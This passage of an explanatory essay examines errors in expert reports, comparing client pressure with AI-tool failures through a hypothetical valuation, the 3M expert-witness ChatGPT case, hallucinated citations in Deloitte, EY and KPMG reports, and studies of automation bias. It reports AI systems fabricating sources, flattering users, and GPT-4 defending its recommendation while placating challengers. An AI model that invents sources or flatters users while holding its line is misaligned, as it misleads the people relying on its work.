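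Changing who chooses and pays the expert can reduce the problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports that a factory met the standard fell by about 80%.

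Because the experiment made all these changes together, it can't show how much the independent pay contributed. Repeating the measurements may account for much of the effect and, unlike independent pay, would also catch errors made by an honest auditor with a broken instrument.

### Why the rules took this shape

Scandals explain part of the emphasis on client pressure. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. After the housing crash, many US lenders had to stop their loan staff from choosing appraisers because lenders had been accused of pressing appraisers for higher values. In England, Part 35 followed Lord Woolf's review of the civil courts, which had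 criticised experts who acted as partisans for the side that paid them.

However, some scandals began with a faulty tool. Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office used in its branches, showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved its data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and branch managers had little chance of finding that evidence. The Post Office had a strong interest in defending its system, so the case involved institutional pressure too. But the false shortfalls came from the software, and stricter rules on experts' fees wouldn't have corrected them.

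A motive is also much easier to regulate than a mistake. An inspector who knows nothing about pumps can find out that one solicitor provides a third of a valuation firm's income. A disciplinary panel can punish a hidden commission without deciding what Ostrey is worth. But showing that the 12% discount rate has no support requires looking for the study, and showing that the formula is wrong requires understanding the licence. Regulators naturally write rules they can enforce at reasonable cost.

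Independence rules have probably lasted mainly because they work on the error they were designed for. A second valuer who has nothing to gain from a high price and no wish to please the solicitor has no reason to write 4% instead of 2%. That valuer may still make mistakes, but the mistakes won't consistently favour the seller. Ding and Nakamura (2016) found that after the US appraisal reform, fewer valuations were inflated and more were below the contract price.

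The invented study has no connection with the valuer's incentives, so an independent reviewer who trusts the footnote will accept the 12% discount rate, as the valuer did. An independent valuer who starts again without the first report would need another source for the rate and might well avoid the error. An equally careful colleague of the original valuer could do the same, because the benefit comes from starting again rather than from independence. If either of them asked the same AI tool for a source, they might get another invented one.

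The old emphasis made sense, because client pressure can change a valuation substantially and until recently few experts had a tool that could invent a source. No profession seems to have good figures comparing how often clients and tools cause errors, so it is hard to say how regulators should now divide their attention. They could add checks on tools and keep the independence rules, since most of the new checks would not replace existing rules.

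### When opposing experts agree on a mistake

Courts and arbitrators are also protected against client-driven error because the other side usually hires an expert too. Suppose Ostrey's owners end up in court and the buyer hires a second valuer. The seller's valuer assumes growth of 4% and reaches £12.5 million. The buyer's valuer assumes 1%, which gives £1 million ÷ (0.12 − 0.01), or about £9.1 million. Each has leaned towards their own client, and the judge can see from the £3.4 million gap that something needs explaining. When the experts meet, they will put the growth rate at the top of their list of disagreements, and the lawyers can question both of them about it.

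The discount rate won't be on that list if both valuers used 12%. They might have asked the same AI tool, or one might have found the figure in the other's report and seen no reason to challenge it. If the right discount rate is 14% and the right growth rate is 2%, Ostrey is worth about £8.3 million, leaving the licence aside. That is below even the buyer's figure. Any value between the two experts' figures would therefore be too high, and the judge would have no warning, because courts normally have little reason to investigate a point that both sides accept.

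Two experts who use the same tool won't always repeat its errors. The tool can answer the same question differently on different days, and two invented studies with different titles would make people suspicious. Opposing parties also have a strong motive to check each other's footnotes. The risk of a shared error going unnoticed is greatest when the error doesn't obviously favour either side and looks like standard practice, such as the wrong choice of formula. The degree to which two users of one model tend to be wrong on the same items is called error correlation.

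### Standards that do cover tools

Professional standards also address software. In 2020, IESBA added automation bias to its code's list of biases that accountants should watch for. Its 2023 revisions on technology, which took effect in December 2024, require accountants who intend to use a tool's output to decide whether the tool is appropriate for that purpose. The code suggests that they consider how heavily they will rely on the output, whether the tool has been tested for that use, whether the input data are suitable, and whether they can understand and explain the tool, with an expert's help if necessary.

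These questions apply well to the Ostrey valuation. A valuer who asked whether anyone had tested the LLM's ability to find published studies might have decided to look up every reference. But the code leaves the answer to the accountant's judgement and doesn't set an acceptable error rate or require a particular test.

IESBA also fitted the new risks into the five existing threats. Its example of a self-interest threat is a tool that is unsuitable for its purpose, although nobody needs to gain from it. Its example of a self-review threat is a tool that the accountant or the firm helped to design. A firm that builds its own valuation software should therefore notice the threat, but a firm that buys an LLM subscription for both authors and reviewers might not. Accountants have a general duty to look for threats beyond these examples, but a busy accountant will probably check the examples first.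 Other parts of the revisions deal with the familiar problem of money from clients, in this case when firms sell or license technology to the companies they audit.

Actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers and pension funds, have more specific rules because much of their work depends on models. Under the US standard, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, which has applied since 2020, actuaries should understand a model's purpose and important weaknesses, even if somebody else built it. The standard suggests testing a model by, for example, checking its formulas, changing one assumption at a time to see whether the result moves sensibly, and comparing its output with past results or another model. It also includes review by another professional as one of several checks for managing the risk of a bad model.

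ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, goes further. It requires a laboratory to validate a method before using it if the laboratory developed the method itself or is using a standard method outside its intended scope. For example, the laboratory can measure a sample whose true value it already knows, or compare its results with those of other laboratories. The standard also requires laboratories to resist commercial pressure, so it covers both errors caused by clients and errors caused by tools.

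Laboratory and actuarial rules are harder to apply to an LLM that helps with a valuation. A laboratory may use one method to measure alcohol in thousands of blood samples, and it can buy samples with a known concentration to test that method. A valuer may ask an LLM for a discount rate, a contract summary and a criticism of the whole report in the same week, and the supplier may update the model in between. Nobody knows the true value of Ostrey either. But a firm could at least test how often its tool invents studies, because it can check whether a cited study exists.

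### What auditing standards leave unclear

Auditing standards are less settled. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) lists questions about technology that the board's standards don't yet answer well, and rates most of those about using tools in audits as high priority. The standards refer to "automated tools and techniques", but auditors have told the board that they can't tell whether the phrase covers a routine calculation in Excel.

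Some firms have started to use AI systems whose workings are hard to inspect, and the IAASB wants to find out whether its quality management principles are enough for these systems. Audit teams can also obtain cheap tools that the firm has never approved. The IAASB thinks the same principles should apply to those tools, but wants more information about how teams are applying the principles.

Firms often buy tools from outside suppliers, who may withhold details of how the tools were built to protect their intellectual property. This makes it hard for a firm to confirm that a tool works as intended. Smaller firms depend more on bought-in tools, but some of their leaders avoid them because they fear trouble with regulators. These difficulties apply to most commercial LLMs, since few audit firms can inspect how a developer trained its model.

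The board is considering whether auditors must always understand a tool's logic or can sometimes concentrate on whether its output is useful for the task. This is one of the hardest questions, because an auditor can follow a spreadsheet formula from input to result, but nobody can do the same with a large neural network. Requiring full understanding could rule out most LLMs. Judging only the output would permit them, but somebody would then need another way to know whether the output is right, and a reviewer reading a fluent paragraph often doesn't have one.

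Regulators' inspections suggest that auditors struggle even with simpler matters. The catalogue reports that auditors don't consistently check whether a tool's input data are relevant and reliable, whether the tool operates as designed, or whether its output serves the intended purpose. The board drafted a requirement to address these failings, but paused its revision of the standard to combine it with related work on how auditors respond to risk.

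Auditors also disagree with regulators about what to do when software flags thousands of transactions as unusual. An auditor may prefer to go back to checking an ordinary sample, but some regulators object that auditors can't "unsee" the warnings. Auditors have also asked what they should record about the data they put into a tool. For an LLM, the same question could apply to prompts and uploaded documents.

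### The 3M case

Client-driven and tool-driven error can be hard to separate when an expert tells the tool what the client wants to hear. A case over a factory explosion in Houston produced unusually clear evidence of this. In January 2020, leaking propylene gas exploded at Watson Grinding and Manufacturing and killed three people. 3M was responsible for inspecting the gas detection system, which failed to warn the workers, according to ABC13's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026).

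Survivors sued 3M. Their lawyers, Arnold & Itkin, allege that the gas sensors had never been wired properly into the factory's control system, and that 3M did not fix the fault during service visits in 2017, 2018 and 2019. 3M denies responsibility and blames Watson Grinding.

3M hired an engineer to write an independent report for its defence, and he charged $90,000 for about 30 pages, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report*. While lawyers were questioning him under oath before the trial, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page "citation overlay" that appeared to be the work of an AI. The questioning stopped for three hours while the expert collected his ChatGPT conversations, which came to 350 pages.

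*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reported on the prompts from court documents. The expert had asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would defend the quality of 3M's work, and told it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". Plagiarism Today reports that at another point he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" He may only have been testing the tool, but a lawyer could use the question to challenge his knowledge of the equipment.

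The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the expert's report and that he had designed the report to favour 3M, according to CBS News. He admitted in court that ChatGPT had created most of it but stood by his qualifications, as Irish Legal News reported in *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*. 3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs then called him to testify.

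On 10 August 2026 the jury awarded 24 plaintiffs $61.5 million and found 3M 30% responsible. 3M plans to appeal and says that neither the evidence nor the law supports the verdict, according to a Houston Chronicle report summarised in Neural IT's *$61.5 Million Verdict in Watson Grinding Explosion Case Puts 3M in Spotlight*.

The expert's prompts may not have decided that verdict, since another jury had already awarded $118 million against 3M in November 2025 without them coming out. In May 2026, a third jury unanimously cleared 3M and decided that Watson Grinding's negligence alone had caused the explosion, as Casady (2026) reported in *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*. That was the conclusion the expert had asked ChatGPT to support. It may have been defensible, but the prompt fixed it in advance, so the expert's report was poor evidence for it.

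The prompts also don't show that 3M asked for any of this. A writer at Plagiarism Today who also works as an expert witness thinks the company was probably caught by surprise. Murrie and colleagues' experiment suggests that a client wouldn't have to ask, since many experts were influenced just by knowing which side had hired them.

The 3M prompt told ChatGPT which side to argue, and ChatGPT complied. A barrister preparing a speech might reasonably want that, but the expert needed to know what the evidence supported. AI models also often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, but the 3M prompt didn't depend on it. Fortune (2026) reported that a study in Science found some degree of sycophancy in all 11 leading AI systems it tested. That study concerned bad advice that could damage people's relationships, so it doesn't measure how a model handles a question about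 gas sensors.

A federal court in New York accepted a different use of ChatGPT in a case about an axe. According to Winston & Strawn, a law firm, the expert had already finished his report when he asked ChatGPT for the best way to fasten the tool's head to its handle, and ChatGPT gave the same answer he had reached. The court saw "little risk" that this had impaired his judgement, since he had based his opinion on decades of experience in manufacturing and engineering. His question also allowed ChatGPT to recommend another method, whereas the request to show that 3M was 0% at fault ruled out an answer such as 30%.

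An opposing expert provides some protection against one-sided prompts. The plaintiffs' expert could have asked the same model to show that 3M was entirely to blame, and the disagreement between the two reports would have been obvious. The Ostrey valuation has no opposing expert unless the sale leads to a dispute. If the valuer asks an LLM to justify growth of 4%, the supervisor will receive several persuasive paragraphs about demand for pumps and may spend an hour trying to decide whether they are right. Reading the prompt would take a few seconds and show that the valuer had chosen the number first.

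## How AI errors have passed through review

The expert in the 3M case told ChatGPT which conclusion he wanted. An AI tool can also put errors into a report when nobody wants a particular answer. In the best-documented example, Deloitte's Australian firm gave a government department a report in July 2025 that cited nonexistent books and articles. Neither the firm nor the department noticed before the report went online. The government later released many of their emails and letters under freedom of information law, so these errors can be traced in unusual detail.

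### Deloitte's report for the employment department

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations, for example by pausing their payments. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system for about A$440,000. The work included checking the system's computer code against the law and the department's own policy. Deloitte had to deliver a Statement of Assurance, which it dated 18 June 2025, and a 237-page final report, which it dated 4 July.

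Deloitte explained in a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025), that it had used AI for two different jobs. The first was analysing the code, which the employment department had agreed to in advance. The tool ran on the department's own cloud account. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, identified the model as GPT-4o.

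The second job came after the team had finished the review but before it issued the documents. The team gave ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI tool, a list of sources and some draft citations, and asked for complete citations in the right style. It also asked them to shorten a summary of a court case. MyAssist ran on GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, both far behind current models. Most people would consider formatting footnotes one of the safest jobs to give an AI tool, and a reviewer who has already read the footnotes has little reason to reread them.

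The final report cited two books that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, never wrote. One of them appeared in six footnotes, with several different page ranges. Another footnote cited a law journal article that does not exist, and three more gave a false title for a real article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney. The report also quoted a judge in the Amato case, a leading case about "robo-debt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. It attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders, which have no such paragraphs.

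Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Crawford's university, noticed one of the invented books because its title was outside her field. "It was either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret," he said, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). Rudge alerted the media, and on 22 August, when the final report was seven weeks old, the Australian Financial Review sent questions to Deloitte and the department.

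An official checked the footnotes three days before Deloitte was due to deliver the report. In emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, she listed twelve formatting problems, nine with broken links and three with page numbers. She or a colleague must have clicked on the links to find some of these, but the invented books and articles had no links, so this check could not have exposed them. She called her list "initial", so the department may have made other checks later that week.

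### How Deloitte corrected it

Deloitte replied to the department on the day the newspaper asked its questions, saying that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only" and supplying replacement sources. For the book cited in six footnotes, it offered a chapter that Crawford had co-written for the same publisher in the same year. An AI tool could plausibly have garbled that chapter into a book while formatting the citation. The replacement for the missing journal article is harder to explain this way. The original article was supposedly about lessons from the social security system, while the replacement was about the structure of the information commissioner's office and appeared in a different journal and a different year.

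Five days later, the journalist asked about the false quotation from the judge. The faulty summary of the case was in the body of the report, so Deloitte's assurance had been wrong.

The department also checked each footnote. It marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review, although many had only small faults, such as a wrong year or a misspelt name. In three footnotes it noticed that Deloitte had given the wrong number for an ombudsman's report, but it passed the same mistake as accurate in two others. Its notes mostly covered whether each source existed and had the right details, and rarely whether the source supported the sentence.

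Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer then directed a review of both documents, according to letters in another release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The corrected version had new footnotes, a new reference list, a rewritten summary of the Amato case and some wording changes. It also disclosed the AI tool that had helped analyse the code. Deloitte did not change any findings or recommendations. The department published this version on 3 October 2025 but replaced it with another corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

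Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587, or about 22% of the total. The department had demanded the money because the report fell short of professional standards and because Deloitte admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Officials also complained that the firm had apologised for the errors without telling them that AI was the cause.

### What is known about Deloitte's internal review

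Deloitte told the Department of Finance in September that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it, and had corrected some errors but missed others. In October, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the employment department because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true if someone read the output but skipped steps that the firm's policies require.

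*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reports that the responsible partner left the firm. The head of the employment department told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI's output.

Deloitte did not explain in these letters who read the final draft, how long they spent on it, or whether anyone outside the team reviewed it. One of the invented books was already in the second footnote of Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), more than two weeks before the date on the final report, so anyone who reviewed the final report had a chance to notice it. The timing of the formatting is consistent with AI tools introducing the errors after reviewers had approved the report, but the earlier footnote is evidence against that explanation.

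Deloitte's account may be incomplete. Two footnotes end in a government web domain followed by "+2" or "+10", which looks like a source label left over from a chatbot's answer. If so, someone may have used a chatbot to find sources as well as to format them. The department marked one of the two footnotes as accurate.

Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because Deloitte had used AI for a core part of the analysis. Deloitte insisted that the findings were unaffected. The false citations may not have affected them, because many of the invented sources were about legal and regulatory theory, while the findings about the computer system rested on code, interviews and internal documents. But correcting the footnotes does not show whether the AI analysed the code well.

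The case is weak evidence about what a full review would catch, because Deloitte says it did not carry one out. It is better evidence that a review process can fail without anyone noticing, at a large firm where all staff had been trained to check AI output.

### A second client report and two marketing publications

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The province paid nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan for staffing its health service and released it in May 2025. That November, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that the plan cited research papers that did not exist.

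Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations" and that the corrections would not affect its findings (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The claim about the findings is harder to accept than the same claim in Australia, because some of the invented papers supported cost-effectiveness analyses. CTV News described one that supposedly weighed the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province instead of from overseas, a choice that a staffing plan should inform. The province asked Deloitte to check its own work, and the body that oversees the province's accountants later said it would not investigate, according to BC FIPA, a freedom of information group.

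Governments paid for both Deloitte reports and expected to act on them. The other two well-known cases, from EY and KPMG, were marketing research, which large firms publish for free to display their expertise and attract clients. No client commissions this research and nobody signs a professional opinion on it, so firms may check it much less carefully than an audit or a valuation. The EY and KPMG cases are therefore weaker evidence about formal sign-off.

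GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, exposed both marketing reports. It has an interest in making the problem look serious, and it ended its EY investigation by inviting readers to try its product. But anyone can check whether a cited article exists, and both firms withdrew their reports. GPTZero's claim that AI wrote much of the text is harder to confirm because AI detectors sometimes flag human writing.

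In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that more than half of the titles in the EY report's list of sources matched nothing real. One was a nonexistent McKinsey report that an obscure financial technology blog had cited six months earlier. Whoever wrote the EY report, human or AI, may have copied the citation from there. A reviewer who searched for the title would have found a web page that appeared to confirm that the McKinsey report existed.

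The EY report also contradicted itself. Its summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and said that 30% to 50% of them go unused. Page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. Ghani, an accounting manager, argues in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA that an ordinary check of whether the figures made sense together would have caught this.

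In June 2026, KPMG International withdrew its report on how companies use AI agents. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that the report's descriptions of their AI systems were wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The report also put the share of chief executives who rank AI as their top investment priority at 55%, but KPMG's own survey, published the same month, found 71%, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

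The KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* is more informative than most accounts of these cases, because the investigators tested whether the sources supported the claims. Of 45 citations, five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had wrong titles or other details, but the investigators could still work out the likely source. They couldn't identify a source for the remaining 12. Of the 33 sources they identified, 12 supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 didn't support it.

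Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. Some of GPTZero's judgements are debatable, but a reviewer who checked only that these five sources existed would probably have passed four citations that did not fully support their claims. Several of the badly garbled citations, however, led to sources that did support the text.

Nobody outside the two firms seems to know what review these reports received. Ghani thinks it almost impossible that they had none, and assumes that somebody did a vague review. GPTZero's investigator suspects that no human at KPMG double-checked the citations, claims or sources, but both are guessing from the same errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, or how extensively.

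### What a reader of the finished report could see

LLM output can go wrong in other ways besides invented citations. The FRC attributes its five kinds of deficient output to limits of the models, such as the finite amount of text they can consider at once. The five differ in how much of the problem a reviewer can see from the finished report alone, such as the Ostrey valuation with its 200 claims.

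Reviewers have the best chance of catching inconsistency, where information contradicts itself. If the summary gives next year's cash flow as £1 million and a later page gives £1.1 million, a careful reader can spot the discrepancy without any other document. But the FRC also counts an answer as inconsistent if it differs from the model's earlier output for no good reason. The valuer's AI tool might suggest a discount rate of 11% on Monday and 12% on Tuesday. If only the 12% goes into the report, the document will be consistent, and the reviewer won't learn that the tool also suggested 11%, which would have raised the valuation by £1.1 million.

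Faulty reasoning, which the FRC defines as unsupported or illogical arguments or conclusions, is often visible too. The report might say that Ostrey's customers renew their orders every year and conclude that its cash flow will grow by 2%. Regular renewals suggest steady sales rather than growth, and the reviewer can object from that page alone. It is harder to notice that a licence ends in six years when the formula that assumes the business will last for ever is on another page. The reviewer can repeat the 40 calculations only if the report includes their inputs.

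A hallucination, such as the invented pump study, looks the same as a fact. A specialist might know the field well enough to be suspicious, as Rudge was, but most reviewers would have to look the study up. They could also look up the 25 statements about the market, but they would need Ostrey's own records to tell whether the AI had invented any of the 120 facts and figures attributed to those records.

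In a distortion, the source is real but the report misrepresents its meaning, emphasis or implications. For example, Ostrey's largest customer may have an option to buy pumps for two more years, which an AI summary may report as a commitment. A reviewer would have to read the clause to find the error, because confirming that the contract exists would not reveal it. The FRC warns that information can become distorted as it passes through several steps, even when each step works as it should. Deloitte took this risk when it asked AI to summarise a summary of the Amato case.

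A reviewer who doesn't already know the business may be unable to spot an omission. Suppose the valuer never read Ostrey's licence agreement and relied on an AI summary that left out the expiry date. The report would value the company at £10 million instead of about £4.3 million, even though all 120 facts and 40 calculations could be correct. According to the FRC, this might happen because a model given a vague request to summarise a long document may shorten every part by a similar amount, even though some parts matter far more than others.

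### Why invented citations dominate the known cases

The four consulting cases all became public because of invented or garbled citations, but this doesn't mean that AI tools mostly make errors of that kind. Citation errors are easier to expose because an outsider can check a citation in a few minutes, without the client's permission, and the result is hard to dispute. Deloitte had no answer when Crawford confirmed that she hadn't written the books. But when the journalist suggested that Carney's article argued against the position it was supposed to support, Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and defended its reading at some length.

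Rudge could not access most of the material behind the Australian report. Some footnotes cited interview records that Deloitte or the department kept on file. The department marked these as accurate, sometimes noting that they were not publicly available. There is no sign that anyone invented an interview, but an outsider could not have found out. AI's most important job on the project, examining the benefits system's code, was also the hardest for outsiders to check. If the tool overlooked a defect, the report would not mention it, and outsiders would have no way to know.

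Some investigators also look only for false citations. GPTZero automatically collects public reports from large consulting firms and scans them for such citations. It found further errors in the EY and KPMG reports, but only after the citations had drawn its attention. Its search would not have flagged a report with real citations and the wrong method.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose AI tools introduce 100 invented citations, 100 distorted sources and 100 serious omissions into published reports, and outsiders discover 30 of the invented citations, 3 of the distortions and 1 of the omissions. The public would then hear about 34 errors, and 88% of them would be invented citations, although these were only a third of all the errors.

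Most expert reports are never published. Only the two owners, their advisers and a bank would normally see the Ostrey valuation, and none of them has much reason to look up a study of the pump industry. Errors that a reviewer catches before a report is issued also stay private, so the known cases include errors that review missed but none that it caught. It is impossible to calculate an error rate from these incidents without the number of AI-assisted reports, the number of errors in them and the number that reviewers corrected.

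Australia's Department of Finance seems to have recognised the difficulty. It asked what Deloitte had done to ensure that similar problems did not "remain undetected elsewhere", and wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year. But an agency could report only the errors it had already noticed, unless it went back and checked.

One of the few counts with a known total comes from scientific publishing. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero scanned more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and found invented citations in at least 53 of them, or about 1%. At least three reviewers had read each paper. However, the figure comes from a field where authors cite heavily and anyone can look up the sources, and it includes only the invented citations that the software could detect. The scan was not designed to count papers that cite a real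 study for a result that isn't in it.

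## How reading an AI draft affects a reviewer's judgement

The reviewers of those NeurIPS papers may never have looked at the reference lists. But even a reviewer who reads every line of an AI-assisted draft sees its answers before working out their own, and that can change what they accept. In the BMJ trial, reviewers missed many errors in work written by people. The best evidence on whether AI makes this worse comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice.

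Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

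Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

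The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. The review article *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulation, incorrect AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals to well below what they had achieved without help.

### Anchoring on the draft's answer

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, even if they know it may be wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring. Suppose the right discount rate for Ostrey is 14%, and the reviewer would have chosen it without seeing another figure first. After reading 12% in the draft, she decides that 12.5% is about right. Leaving the licence aside, that lowers the valuation from £10 million to £9.5 million, whereas 14% would have lowered it to £8.3 million. She has corrected less than a third of the error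 and may feel that she challenged the draft properly.

A 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues became the standard example of how strongly a suggested answer can affect experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong.

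More recent work found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated what share of a tissue sample was tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among those where this mistake was possible. Correct advice fixed 29 wrong judgements, so on that threshold the AI's advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected.

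A trainee's draft can anchor a reviewer too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether AI makes a difference in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, telling some that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

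When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark if they thought an AI had given the score, but when it was too lenient, believing it came from an AI made no detectable difference. If valuers behave the same way, they may be slow to question a strict-looking figure from an AI, such as a discount rate that is too high. Reviewers who look for client-driven error would probably also accept that figure, because it works against the client.

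### When a draft looks finished

*When the draft becomes the truth* (Cooke, 2026) describes an AI-assisted accounting draft that reached a client without challenge because the writing looked finished. This is only an anecdote, but the reviewers' reaction is understandable. A trainee who can explain a discount rate clearly has usually understood it, so clear writing used to be some evidence of good work. But an LLM can write as clearly about an invented study as about a real one.

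*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. The evidence is better for citations, which can also make a draft look reliable.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an LLM's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the LLM's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

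These numbers are small. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the sources generously. Even so, the result is a problem for the usual advice to check the citations, because a reviewer who opens a real source and misreads it may be more confident in a wrong answer than one who never looked.

A reviewer can also ask the AI to justify itself. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics. When they challenged it further, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same recommendation. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may respond differently. But the researchers'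 advice to check the output outside the chat still makes sense, because another answer from the same chat is not independent evidence.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People search less well when they seldom find anything, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe later found a similar problem among newly trained airport security screeners. People who rarely find a target stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

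*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect among people who label data for AI systems. In one experiment, they missed more than half the targets when 10% of the items contained one. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but it didn't help in that case, because a majority vote fails when most voters are wrong. A second reviewer of an expert report may still help, since one person who finds an error can stop the report.

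The Ostrey report has three wrong claims out of 200, or 1.5%. Reading a valuation is very different from searching a picture, so the percentages from picture searches don't apply here. But a reviewer who found nothing wrong in the last four reports will probably expect the fifth to be fine.

A better AI tool could therefore help less than its lower error rate suggests. In a hypothetical example, an old tool leaves 10 errors in a report and the reviewer misses 40% of them, so four reach the client. A new tool leaves only four errors, but the reviewer has become less alert and misses 75% of them, so three reach the client. The tool's errors have fallen by 60%, but the number reaching the client has fallen by only 25%.

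*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that people relax quickly after seeing an obvious failure. Its participants supervised AI agents, whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign of failure. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With so few cases, the difference could be partly luck. Participants were often very confident after missing a defect, and seeing how they had done in the previous round did not make their confidence more accurate.

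### More reports for each reviewer

AI may also weaken review simply by helping authors write faster. Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a month and receives 10 reports, each with 200 checkable claims. She can spend three hours on each report, or 54 seconds per claim. If the valuers use AI to write 20 reports a month and the firm doesn't add reviewers, she has 27 seconds per claim.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked figures against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each one. The researchers had deliberately made some of the figures wrong. Participants spent an average of about 55 seconds checking each figure, with the source table in front of them. They were not professionals, but their task was close to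 an auditor's.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions counted. The wrong formula in the Ostrey report is this harder kind of error. If the reviewer has half the time, she will probably finish the easy checks and skip the most important one.

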